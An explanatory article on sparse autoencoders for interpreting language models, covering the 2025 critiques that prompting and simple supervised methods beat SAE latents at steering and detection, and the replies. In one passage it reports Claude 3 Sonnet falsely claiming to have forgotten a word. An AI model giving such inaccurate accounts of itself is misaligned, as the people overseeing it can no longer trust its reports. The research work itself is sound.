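# Sparse autoencoders compared with simple baselines: the 2025 critiques and the replies

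## How sparse autoencoders work and what they are compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program or a flattering tone. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs by how its parts work, and it became one of the field's most popular tools in 2023 and 2024. Between January and March 2025, several groups found that SAEs mostly performed worse on practical tasks than older methods that needed less compute.

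### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so activations can be described using directions in that space. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most SAE work takes its activations from this stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, partly because the stream combines the parts of a property that several earlier layers compute separately.

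A neuron, a single coordinate inside a layer, is a poor unit to inspect because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, because each feature gets its own direction and the directions may overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features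 were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network stored extra ones at oblique angles. This overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature also produces a faint signal for its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference stays low, and a nonlinear step can remove the faint signals.

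How far this applies to real language models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear, and two years later Templeton and colleagues still described superposition as a useful but little-tested theory. Superposition is also not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found them even in networks trained to be so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain this with an example of four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron marks only the first context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it marks the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training for prediction favours the mixed neuron. Because of this result, the Anthropic team moved away from building interpretable networks and towards analysing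 ones that were already trained.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does the taking apart. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations on one token. The SAE has a single hidden layer of units, its latents, and there are many more of them than there are entries in $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from the result:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

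ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent thus has two directions: an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, which detects, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which writes. With decoder directions of length one, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so that most latents stay at zero on any given token. Training uses no labels. Anthropic's papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they match what the model represents, but whether they do is part of the dispute.

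In a small example with two-dimensional activations and three latents, the decoder directions point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder directions are the same, all biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.3), the three products are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU keeps only the first, so the decoder rebuilds (2, 0). The squared error is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.2, for a loss of 0.29. If the first two features are present together, each at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the products are 1, 1 and −2. The right two latents are active, but at half the true strength because their directions partly cancel, and the squared error rises to 1. This interference does little harm only if such features rarely occur together.

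The same example exposes a flaw in the penalty. In the first case an activation of 1.95 in place of 2 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.2875, although it makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and it motivated several of the later designs:

- The ReLU SAE is the original version, with the penalty above.
- The TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
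- BatchTopK spreads the same quota over a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries of latents inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations by itself, which encourages the smallest to hold the general concepts.

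An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Its explained variance, as defined in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning inactive over ten million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, changed the training recipe and reduced the dead share to 7% in a TopK SAE of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

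Those models were closed. Most outside work has relied on open models, and above all on Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. A shared collection mattered because training SAEs takes a lot of data. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma Scope's SAEs with 16,400 latents needed 4 billion tokens of text each, and those with a million latents needed 16 billion.

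### Labels, detection and steering

Training produces latents without labels. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and usually has a language model describe what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows such passages for latents of many open SAEs, with a histogram of each latent's activations and the words that its decoder direction makes most and least likely.

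The auto-interpretability score measures how well a latent's written description predicts its activity. A language model sees only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on other passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of the paper's dictionaries, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", 0.33 for parts of personal names, 0.55 for words with the letter W, 0.57 for the number 5, with some activity on names, and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". The negative score means that the predictions were slightly anticorrelated with the latent's activity. On average, the SAE latents scored far above single coordinates, random directions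 and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This lead shrank with depth. Independent component analysis matched the SAE by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage over the alternatives.

A high score does not guarantee a correct label. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on it because the measure gives more weight to covering the active cases than to avoiding false alarms. Labels based on the strongest examples may also fail to describe weaker activations. Claude 3 Sonnet's most famous latent is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was not trained on images. The essay *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that at the latent's median activation, the text is irrelevant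 to the bridge by Anthropic's own rating. Templeton and colleagues had noted that weak activations shift towards other landmarks, and argued that the strong ones matter most because they affect the output most. That is a fair reply when the goal is to change the model's behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone building a detector, which has to classify the weak cases too.

To detect a concept, the encoder computes $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and the input is flagged when the value is high. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeded 5. The latent was better at avoiding false alarms than at catching every case. In some passages it stayed at zero on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. One human concept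 can therefore be split across several latents, and the split changes with the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE and eleven in their largest.

Steering uses the decoder. While the model runs, one adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number α is the steering factor. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method, clamping, which holds the latent at a chosen value. With the bridge latent clamped to ten times its highest natural activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, a post Anthropic published that week, made this the best-known example of the method. A latent for errors in code gave a more informative result. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct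 code. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model print the output that the repaired program would have given, despite a real bug. The latent's label was based on where it was active, so its effect on the output was an independent check of that label.

### The rival methods

Detection and steering can both be done with older methods. The simplest is prompting, which means describing the wanted behaviour in the model's input, or asking the model whether a passage concerns a given topic. Prompting needs no labelled data or access to activations. Fine-tuning needs examples of the wanted output, and changes the model's weights by training it further on them.

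The other two rivals work on activations, as SAEs do, but start from labelled text. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on passages that show a concept and subtracts the average on passages that do not:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{-}$$

Adding the direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ steers the model, and the product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ serves as a detector. A steering vector is any direction used for steering, whatever its origin. A linear probe is a classifier that computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ and turns the result into a probability, with $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples.

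Training an SAE requires no labels, but picking the right latent for a task requires either trusting its description or having some labelled examples. An SAE probe, a linear classifier on a few selected latents, needs labels just as an ordinary probe does. The latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they may miss some that the activations have if the reconstruction is imperfect. An SAE probe can therefore outperform an ordinary probe only if the latents put the information in a form that is easier to learn from, for instance when examples are few or noisy.

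The usual measure for detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Evaluation without a list of true features

For years few researchers compared SAEs with these alternatives, because they had no known set of correct features to check a dictionary against. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) write in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, nobody knows a model's true features, and people train SAEs to find them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether their SAE worked and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several signs, including reconstruction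 error and whether the latents looked sensible to a reader.

Both signs can mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with a latent for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly using one latent per token, yet would explain nothing. Reconstruction scores also depend heavily on how they are calculated. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's output, the model kept 98.2% of its performance by the usual measure, which counts performance with those activations set to zero as 0%. By the team's own measure, the modified model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

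The case for SAEs in 2023 and 2024 therefore rested mostly on readable latents, striking steering demonstrations and an argument about efficiency. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for specific features, change its behaviour predictably and show which properties of an input it was using. Templeton and colleagues compared SAEs directly with probes and steering vectors. They argued that a probe needs its own dataset for each concept, whereas one trained SAE supplies millions of directions that a researcher can search with a prompt or two. An SAE can also uncover things nobody thought to look for. For example, when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it replied that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this answer, and when they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and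 replied that it could not forget it.

Templeton and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment. For a few concepts, they took the same handful of examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latent succeeded. This favours SAEs when examples are very scarce. But with only one or a few examples on each side, a difference of activations also captures accidental differences between the prompts, so the test is weak evidence about difference-in-means with a proper dataset. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage mattered in practice.

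In the same months, two other groups moved towards tasks with a measurable outcome. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled classification datasets and measured how well the best single latent could predict each label. Latents did better than single coordinates of the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline, since a linear probe can use all the coordinates at once. Makelov and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a task it performs well. They built a supervised dictionary from labels for the names and their order, and compared how well it and SAEs could be used to edit the model's answer. The SAEs had learned interpretable latents for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary, even when they were trained on data from the task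 itself.

That was one task in one small model, and it did little to slow the method's spread. The results that changed the discussion arrived early in 2025:

- **January 2025:** Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and simple supervised methods outperformed SAE latents at steering and at detecting concepts.
- **January 2025:** Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often got auto-interpretability scores close to those for trained models.
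- **February 2025:** Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage.
- **March 2025:** Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes beat SAE probes at recognising harmful requests, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

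## The AxBench steering comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs, supervised activation methods, fine-tuning and prompting on the same two tasks. In the steering task, a method must make a language model work a given concept into its answers. In the detection task, it must recognise passages that contain the concept. No direct comparison of all these methods existed when the group released the benchmark in January 2025. They published the peer-reviewed version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with the claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs still in the title. The results support that claim for SAEs as the group used them, but several of the simple baselines also did badly.

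### Concepts and data

The concepts come from Neuronpedia's automatically written labels for Gemma Scope latents. Wu and colleagues drew 500 for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models. Since every concept is the label of a particular latent, the SAE method can start with that latent instead of searching for one.

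For each concept, the supervised methods get 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept by working it into answers to ordinary instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the prompt template for this step and prints it in full. The template requires the answer to relate to the concept even if the answer does not quite make sense.

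The detection test adds hard negatives, which do not occur in the training data. Wu and colleagues made them by having a language model list words that are related to the concept but have a second meaning, and then write passages that use the second meaning. For a concept about riversides, a hard negative might be a passage about a bank that lends money. A detector that has only learned to react to the word "bank" would wrongly flag this passage.

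To test steering, AxBench has the model answer ten everyday instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests. It uses five to choose the steering factor for that concept and the other five to compute the score.

### The methods and their formulas

Difference-in-means and the SAE both steer by adding a scaled vector to the activation at every token $t$ in one layer, $\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$. For difference-in-means, $\mathbf{v}$ is computed from the training examples. For the SAE, it is $\mathbf{d}_i$, the decoder direction of the latent whose label is the concept. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the latent, as Anthropic had done for its Golden Gate demonstration, but clamping scored lower than addition on average.

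ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, is the group's own method. It learns a single direction $\mathbf{w}$ for both tasks. As a detector, it computes $a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t)$ on each token. During training, the average of the $k$ highest detection values in the example sets how strongly the direction acts:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j\Big)\mathbf{w}$$

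Training then adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ to minimise

$$-\log P(\mathbf{y} \mid \text{instruction}, \mathbf{w}) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{TopK}} a_j$$

The first term is small when the steered model assigns a high probability to the example answer $\mathbf{y}$. The second lowers the detection values on all but a few tokens, so that the direction responds only to those few. At test time a chosen factor α replaces the bracket, and ReFT-r1 then has the same form as the other two methods but gets its direction differently. Unlike difference-in-means, which only compares activations, ReFT-r1 adjusts its direction according to the effect on the model's output.

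Adding a linear probe's weight vector to the activations can also steer the model. The supervised steering vector is a direction trained only to make the example answers more probable. LoRA and LoReFT allow larger changes. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weight matrices, and LoReFT learns to edit the activations within a small subspace, at several layers and only on some tokens of the prompt.

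For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the instruction goes before the user's request. According to the template, the answer should mention the concept even where it seems out of place.

### The score

GPT-4o-mini judges every answer three times, each time on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. It rates whether the concept is present ($C$), whether the answer relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether the text is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

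$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}, \qquad S = 0 \text{ if any rating is } 0$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The harmonic mean suits steering because the two easy ways to fail, ignoring the concept and repeating it until the answer is useless, both score 0.

An answer with no zero among its three ratings scores at least 1, from three ratings of 1, and at most 2. The share of a method's answers that avoided a zero therefore lies between half its average score and the full average. An average of 0.165 means that between 8% and 17% of the answers had no zero among their three ratings.

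Detection uses AUROC. A detector's value for a passage is its highest value on any token.

### What the results show

The table gives the main results of Wu and colleagues. SAE-A is a variant that selects the latent that best separates the training examples by AUROC, without using the latents' labels. Bag of words is a classifier that uses only word counts.

| Method | Average detection AUROC | Average steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
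|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
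| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – | – | – | – |

Prompting steers best on average, but its lead comes entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT matches it. Prompting has two scores there, 0.698 and 0.731. Since it does not depend on a layer, the difference comes almost entirely from the different sets of 500 concepts, and shows roughly how much a score can vary when the method stays the same.

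The title's "simple baselines" loosely describes the methods that beat the SAE at steering. Prompting is simple to use, but it relies on a model that has already learned to follow instructions. LoRA, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 all train by gradient descent on each concept. Of the methods that only compute a direction from activations, only difference-in-means beat the SAE, by an average of 0.074. Its lead was over 0.1 in two settings and under 0.03 in the others. By the reasoning above, at most 24% of the difference-in-means answers passed on all three counts, so neither it nor the SAE would be much use for the task as Wu and colleagues set it up.

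The SAE also beat some methods that had labelled data, including the linear probe and the supervised steering vector. Its win over the vector depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues trained the vector. They kept the steering factor at 1 during training, and the vector scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists later scores of 0.663 and 0.788 for the same kind of vector, obtained by varying the factor during training and then selecting one for each concept. The original ranking therefore underestimated what supervised vectors can do.

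Good detection also did not predict good steering. The linear probe detects almost perfectly but steers worse than the SAE. SAE-A, which uses labelled examples to choose a latent from the same dictionary, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent chosen using only the encoder will not necessarily have a good decoder. The SAE's poor detection was mostly due to the choice of latent, which labelled data can fix, but its poor steering has another cause or requires a different way of choosing latents. Bao and colleagues list a steering score of 0.546 on Gemma-2-9B, up from 0.191, for SAE latents that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov selected by their effect on the output.

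The detection results also call for some caution. Word counts alone reach 0.914, within 0.03 of the best method and almost level with SAE-A, despite the hard negatives. Evidently, most of these concepts are easy to recognize from vocabulary. The test can show that a labelled latent is a bad detector, since its score of 0.695 is far below the word-count score. But it provides little evidence about which method would best detect something that has no characteristic words, such as an intention to deceive.

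### Objections to the design

The first concern is the list of concepts. Every concept comes from the SAE's own dictionary, which helps the SAE because it is never tested on a concept it failed to learn. But the concepts are labelled automatically, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to be shallow. If a label is wrong, the SAE has to produce a concept that its latent does not represent, while every other method learns the labelled concept from examples or reads it in the prompt. The list also suits prompting, because it contains only concepts that someone has already put into words. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply to AxBench, replaces the automatic labels with supervised ones and reaches the opposite conclusion about SAEs.

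The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also handicapped by a mismatch. Google DeepMind had trained them on the base model, which only continues text, but Wu and colleagues applied them to the chat version. For Gemma-2-9B, they used SAEs trained on the chat model. If the mismatch were the main problem, SAE steering should work better on the 9B model. Instead, the steering score is about 0.165 on both models, and detection with the labelled latent is worse on the 9B model. The models differ in other ways too, so the mismatch may still have done some harm, but the comparison shows no sign of a large effect.

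GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and also judged the answers, so it could favour methods that imitate its own style. Five people rated a sample of 30 steered answers, taken from six methods on Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues report that the judge's ratings correlated with the people's ratings at 0.58, and that the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, but people do not agree very closely on these ratings. That much noise cannot explain a gap of 0.7 between prompting and the SAE, but it is a good reason not to read much into a gap of 0.02. Yang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with examples and steering prompts from a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and prompting again did better than most of the activation methods.

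The judge's instructions have a more serious limitation. The instruction rating covers only whether the answer is on the same topic as the request, not whether it is coherent or informative, so a steered model can get full marks for a wrong answer. Bao and colleagues point out that the training data also doesn't teach any balance between the concept and the request, because the examples show only the concept. AxBench measures whether a method can insert a topic into fluent text, but making a model more honest or less biased also requires leaving the rest of its behaviour intact.

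### Newer methods and the lead of prompting

By 2026, several trained methods had scored higher than prompting on the benchmark's own measure. Most researchers reported results for layer 20, so the scores in the next table are comparable. The rows marked "new concepts" show scores on concepts that were not in the steering method's training data.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
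| SAE, labelled latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Prompting, new concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 |

RePS is a 2025 method from several members of the AxBench team. It trains a steering vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so that the steered model is more likely to produce the one with the concept. HyperSteer, also from 2025, is a separate network that takes a description of the concept as input and generates a steering vector.

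A-PSR came out of an attempt to find out what prompting does to activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. On some tokens the prompt made a large difference, and on others almost none. Steering with a constant direction, which acts equally on every token, looks quite different. They therefore let the strength depend on the activations:

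$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b)\,\mathbf{z}$$

This has the same form as a single SAE latent, with $\mathbf{w}$ used to detect and $\mathbf{z}$ to write. SAE training fits both vectors to reconstruct activations, whereas A-PSR, which has one such unit in every layer, fits them to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes.

Their single-layer results suggest that the choice of direction had been a bigger problem than the constant strength, at least on the larger model. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector trained to copy the prompt's effect scored 0.903, against 0.322 for difference-in-means, and varying its strength by token made no difference (0.900). On the 2B model, the same training objective scored only 0.311 and 0.367. One direction at one layer can therefore steer better than the low AxBench scores for simple steering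 vectors suggest.

FLAS, introduced by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Steering Vector*, has the highest scores. It replaces the fixed vector with a network that reads the concept's description and moves the activations in three steps, recalculating the direction at each step and for each token. The network has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B, and was trained on about 16,000 concepts. It did worse with fewer training concepts, and needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to beat prompting. On the 2B model its lead is large even for new concepts, but on the 9B model its lead for new concepts is 0.022, too small to be a clear win given the noise in the ratings.

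Ordinary fine-tuning scores have also improved. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA reaches 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. A lighter method, a shift adapter, reaches 0.867. For both methods, the learning rate for each concept was chosen using results on the other 499 concepts, so the gain does not come from tuning on the test concept. Most of the early fine-tuning scores were probably too low because of how the models were trained.

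Bao and colleagues tried a smaller intervention. Their vector acts on only four tokens of the prompt, two at the start and two at the end, and training sets both its strength and its direction. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.803, above prompting's 0.698. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.905, below prompting's 1.075. On Qwen2.5-32B, where they tested 100 concepts, it scored 1.102, slightly above prompting's 1.060.

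### The cost of steering

These scores don't measure the damage steering does to other abilities. Bao and colleagues tested steered models on a short version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Gemma-2-9B normally solves 93% of them. It solved 88.6% with a steering prompt for an unrelated concept, 66.8% with their four-token vector, and 4.2% with a vector trained the same way but applied to every token. Such a vector can still do well on AxBench, because a fluent answer about the right subject gets full marks even if its arithmetic is wrong.

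Yang and colleagues tested this problem more broadly, comparing 23 methods on the 500 concepts and measuring eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, fluency and truthfulness, and changes in bias and in the refusal of harmful requests. A-PSR again beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. On Gemma-2-9B, at the steering strength that gave its best overall score, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, while the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. Because this result could depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten on concept expression and damage together in more than 99.8% of the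 draws for each model. When the weights were concentrated on only a few measures, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

A smaller comparison on Gemma-2-2B shows the tradeoff between expressing a concept and staying relevant to the instruction. With English instructions, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points and lowered the relevance rating by 0.11. The corresponding changes were 1.31 and 0.48 for A-PSR, and 1.06 and 0.67 for FLAS. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, prompting kept its full effect, but FLAS kept less than half, although it had the highest score on AxBench. Yang and colleagues left out any method that improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in English, and neither the SAE nor SAE-A is among the thirteen that remain.

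Prompting also works well for some requests about form. Heyman and Vandeputte tested their method on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of sections or a particular format. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting satisfied 85.7% of them and the best activation steering method satisfied 71.9%, although activation steering did better than prompting on two of the other three models. Combining the two worked best. On Gemma-2-9B, a prompt plus a single-layer version of their method reached 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

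## Does better choice of latents close the steering gap?

The main reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong latents. The benchmark's labels describe what a latent detects, but steering depends on how the latent changes the model's output, and several groups have since found that the two differ for many latents. Leaving out latents with little effect on the output raises the average SAE steering score, by 70% or more in most tests. But this also removes those latents' concepts from the test, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

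### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input latents, which capture patterns in the text that the model reads, from output latents, which have an understandable effect on the text that it writes. To tell them apart, they first use the logit lens to find, for each decoder direction, a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens it favours most. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the decoder direction. That step normally turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

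For the input score, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 passages in which the latent is strongly active and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change:

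$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{original}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all next tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that steering adds to one of the listed tokens. It requires no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent to compute.

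One latent in layer 8, active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the group steered the model with it on the prompt "She saw a", moderate strengths had no clear effect. A high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". With this latent, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair at a suitable strength, and only the word "hair" at a higher one.

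These roles depend heavily on depth. In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both. Those that did often made the model write a word that commonly accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write about "lenses".

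Arad and colleagues then counted how often tokens from a latent's list appeared in short steered texts. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number at random changed little. Some of this increase is to be expected, because the selection rule and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the labelled concept.

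### The gain on AxBench

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues report that filtering latents improved steering scores two- to threefold. They compare their filtered scores, 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues published. But their own unfiltered run scored 0.293 and 0.387. Measured against that run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

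The rest of the improvement came from changes to the test. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer separately. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench would score both answers 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. The paper nevertheless compares its SAE results with the original scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1, and its conclusion that filtered SAEs are competitive with supervised methods depends on that comparison.

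When a concept's own latent fails, the filter removes the concept-latent pair rather than substituting a better latent. The filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500. A stricter filter didn't always help. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338, and most of the gain appeared only at 0.1.

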